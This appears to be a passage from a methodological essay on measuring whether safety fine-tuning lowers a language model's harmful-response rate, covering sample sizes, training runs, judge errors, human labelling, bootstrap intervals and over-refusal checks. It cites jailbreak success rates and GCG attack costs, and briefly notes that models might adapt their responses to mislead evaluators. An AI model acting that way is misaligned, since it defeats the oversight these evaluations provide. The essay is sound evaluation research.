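| Item | What to report | Redesigned study |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The requests, languages and settings it covers, and whether it concerns a released model or a training method | The training method lowers the average harmful-response rate on single English requests in ten named categories |
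| Counts | Harmful and total responses for each model and training run, as well as percentages | 10,000 baseline responses and 2,000 from each of five runs |
| Discordant prompts | The two-by-two table, or the results for each prompt if there are several responses | Results for all 2,000 prompts, and a two-by-two table for each run |
| Difference | A 95% interval for the absolute difference | An interval in percentage points from resampling prompts and runs |
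| Baseline | Fresh responses under the same settings, labelled at the same time | All responses shuffled together before labelling |
| Repetition | Temperature, responses per prompt, number of runs and choice of checkpoint | Five baseline responses per prompt and one from each run, at the temperature users get; the last checkpoint of every run |
| Judge errors | False flags and missed harm for each model, with the number of human labels | Human labels for every flagged response, and for 1,500 unflagged ones from before fine-tuning and 1,500 from after |
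| Prompts | Their source, any families, any overlap with training data, and whether a model's failures influenced the choice | 2,000 new prompts, 200 per category, none of them tried on the baseline first |
| Over-refusal | Refusals of harmless requests, with an interval for the change | 1,000 safe prompts and a margin of 2 points |
| Rules | The main outcome, analysis, handling of missing verdicts and stopping rule, all fixed in advance | A dated plan, with no prompts or runs added after the results |

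The settings to report include details that researchers often leave out, such as the chat template (the formatting around each message) and the precision at which the weights are stored. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on the same Llama model in several reasonable configurations. It succeeded on 77% of prompts in one configuration, 85% with a different chat template, and 71% with the weights stored at lower precision. They used only 100 prompts, so chance may explain some of these gaps, but both settings are easy to keep the same before and after fine-tuning.

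The judge needs the same care, because it can answer identical requests differently. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, sent a judge the same requests on consecutive days. Their plan required an agreement of 0.99, but they measured 0.78. In a later test, agreement was about 0.80 whether they repeated the requests on the same day or on another, so the cause was mostly noise rather than an overnight change in the judge. A harmful-or-harmless label should be more stable, because their judge had to rank ten candidates, some almost tied. Shuffling the before and after responses together protects the comparison from both noise and changes in the judge.

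Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot using about 2% of their requests would have shown that their thresholds could not be reached. For the redesigned study, 2% is 400 responses, so the original test can serve as the pilot.

The plan also needs a rule for when to stop adding prompts. Otherwise, a developer could keep adding them until the drop in harmful responses became statistically significant. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for software-engineering tools built on language models, already requires a stopping rule where one applies. The developer also needs a rule for choosing a checkpoint without using the safety score. When the fine-tuning is for a task other than safety, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing the settings by accuracy on that task.

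### Why 2,000 prompts and five runs

The size of the study follows from the variances estimated earlier: a standard deviation of 0.8 points between training runs, and the prompt and response variances behind the paired standard error of 0.83 points. With n prompts, R runs, K baseline responses per prompt and one response per prompt from each run, the variance of the drop, in squared percentage points, is about

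0.64/R + 96/n + 90/(n × K) + 90/(n × R).

If a single run gives several responses per prompt, the last term shrinks accordingly.

| Prompts | Training runs | Total responses | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 800 | 1.15 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.88 points |
| 400 | 5 | 4,000 | 0.68 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 0.84 points |
| 2,000 | 5 | 20,000 | 0.44 points |
| 2,000 | 10 | 40,000 | 0.35 points |

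With one run, increasing the number of responses from 4,000 to 20,000 barely changes the standard error, but then increasing the number of runs from one to five nearly halves it.

A developer who can't afford five runs of a large model can do one run and limit the claim to the released model. With 2,000 prompts, five responses per prompt from each model and the same human labelling, the standard error is about 0.3 points. To credit the safety examples in particular, the developer also needs sham runs, and five of these add another 10,000 responses.

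### The labelling effort

If the true rates are 3% and 1.25%, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity will flag about 775 of the 20,000 responses. People read all of these, plus the 3,000 sampled unflagged responses, 1,500 from each group. They should expect to find about five missed harmful responses from the baseline and two from the fine-tuned models. If they found none in one group's sample, missed harm could still be as high as 0.2% of that group's unflagged responses. Uncertainty about missed harm raises the standard error of the drop from 0.44 to about 0.47 percentage points.

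This design uses the judge only to decide which responses people read, so it doesn't need a correction formula. For developers who do use the formula, Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten harmful and ten harmless responses to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two groups. That is too few when harm is rare. A judge with 98% specificity would correctly classify all ten harmless responses 82% of the time, giving an estimated specificity of 100%.

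The human labels need checking too. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, hired labellers had to pass a ten-question quiz, and the researchers agreed with 95% of the 90 labels they reviewed, a good result for difficult responses. But if the true harmful rate is 1%, a labeller who wrongly marks even 1% of ordinary refusals as harmful would roughly double the measured rate. The redesigned study therefore has two people label each response without knowing which model wrote it, and a third settles disagreements.

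| Task | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged responses, two readers | 775 | 1,550 |
| Unflagged sample, two readers | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Sample of responses to safe prompts, two readers | 400 | 800 |
| Third reader, if 5% need one | about 210 | about 210 |

At one minute per label, this takes about 143 hours, or roughly $7,000 at $50 an hour. Technical responses would take longer. Having two people read all 20,000 responses would take about 670 hours.

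### Resampling whole prompts and whole runs

Treating the 20,000 responses as independent would give a standard error of 0.20 points, less than half the correct value, so the analysis uses the Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues, described earlier. For one fixed baseline and five fine-tuned models, it works as follows:

1. Give each response a value. A harmful response that the judge flagged counts as 1. A harmful response from the unflagged sample counts as about 6.4, because it stands for the unflagged responses that nobody read. Everything else counts as 0.
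2. Draw 2,000 prompts at random with replacement. If a prompt comes up twice, all its responses count twice, for the baseline and for every run. If prompts come in families, draw whole families.
3. Draw five training runs with replacement, so that some runs count more than once and others not at all.
4. Subtract the average rate of the drawn runs from the baseline's rate on the drawn prompts.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

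With only five runs, the interval calculation understates the variation between them, giving an interval of about ±0.86 points instead of about ±1.04. Widening it by a fifth roughly corrects this. The developer should also publish the rate for each run, since one bad run matters to anyone who plans to reuse the fine-tuning method.

NIST's AI 800-3 report proposes another approach, a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the variation from each source in a single equation. The report applies it to 22 AI models on three capability benchmarks and finds that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. With five runs and few harmful responses, though, the result would depend heavily on the mixed model's assumptions, so I would use it only as a check.

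### Three verdicts

Before the test, the developer also states the smallest improvement that would matter. For the redesigned study, suppose it is 1.5 percentage points, half the baseline rate of 3%.

| Verdict | Criterion for the 95% interval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement shown | The whole interval is above zero | 0.7 to 2.8 points |
| No conclusion possible | The interval includes both zero and 1.5 points | −0.2 to 1.9 points |
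| Improvement of 1.5 points or more ruled out | The whole interval is below 1.5 points | −0.9 to 1.2 points |

An interval from 0.2 to 1.2 points meets two of these criteria, and the developer should report both that the method helps and that the improvement is smaller than the amount that would matter. If the whole interval is below zero, the method made the model worse.

"Improvement shown" also requires that two other conditions hold. The interval must stay above zero when every missing verdict is counted against the fine-tuned models, and the interval for over-refusal must rule out a rise of more than 2 points. The 1,000 safe prompts are about enough to rule out such a rise if 5% of them are discordant and the five runs refuse at similar rates. If the over-refusal condition isn't met, the developer can still report fewer harmful responses, but can't claim that the model is safer and otherwise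 as useful.

If the true drop in the harmful-response rate is 1.75 points, the redesigned study has about a 90% chance of showing an improvement. If training has no effect, the study has roughly an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of 1.5 points. The original 400-prompt test could neither show that the training method reduces harmful responses nor rule out a 1.5-point drop from it. Its interval for the drop runs from about −0.5 to 4.0 points, and the upper end exceeds the baseline rate.

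### Is this too much to ask?

Detecting a fall in the rate of harmful responses from 30% to 10% takes only about 60 prompts per model, but detecting a fall from 3% to 1% takes about 760, even though both are reductions of two-thirds. This weakens one objection to stricter evaluation that Beyer and colleagues discuss, which is that small prompt sets need few resources and are enough to detect large effects.

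The argument about compute mostly concerns attacks. GCG's default settings need 256,000 forward passes (single runs of text through the model) for each prompt. Generating the redesigned study's 20,000 responses, at 500 tokens each, takes about 10 million passes, roughly as many as GCG needs for 40 prompts. Small private subsets also shift computation to other researchers, who must rerun every earlier method on the new subset to make a fair comparison.

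Judges keep improving, and those in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are not the newest. A better judge would reduce the labelling in the redesigned study. Raising specificity from 98% to 99.5% would cut the number of false flags from 392 (of 775 flags) to about 98. But people would still have to establish that specificity for each fine-tuned model, because other judges make many of the same mistakes. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that all the other judges had got wrong.

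*A Coin Flip for Safety* also provides 41 requests that are easier to judge, on which judges' average accuracy rises from 57% to 70%. Testing only on these would reduce the errors, but the safety claim would then cover only easier-to-judge requests, and fine-tuning may matter most on the harder ones.

Machine learning has progressed despite noisy metrics because errors partly cancel out over many comparisons and real advances accumulate. Improvements in image recognition developed on one dataset have often carried over to others, and image generation advanced quickly while researchers criticized its standard measures. A developer deciding whether to release one model has only one comparison, so it can't rely on errors cancelling out. Noisy metrics can also slow a whole field. Beyer and colleagues note that protecting image classifiers from manipulated pictures remains largely unsolved after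 a decade of work, in part because faulty tests hid which defenses worked.

They also say models might adapt their responses to mislead evaluators, in which case researchers should study what happens inside the model instead. Better statistics can't solve that problem, because the redesigned study would still measure only test responses.

### A lighter version for exploratory work

Most fine-tuning experiments don't lead to a public claim, so spending 143 hours on labelling for each would be wasteful. The original test, with 400 prompts, one training run, one response per prompt and one judge, is about the right size for the small fixed subsets that Beyer and colleagues propose for quick experiments. The developer still reruns the baseline. One person reads the 17 flagged responses and 100 unflagged ones from each model, which takes less than four hours.

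The write-up needs the counts, the two-by-two table, the interval and a sentence on how the developer chose the prompts. It should call the result exploratory and leave the percentage reduction out of the headline. It only has to support a decision on whether to run a larger test. Nine prompts improved and two got worse, which is a good enough reason to run one, but the larger test needs new prompts.

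Beyer and colleagues worry that if reviewers accept results from the small subset, nobody will run the full test. They want each dataset's documentation to state which claims the subset can support, and they want reviewers to require the full set for the main claims.
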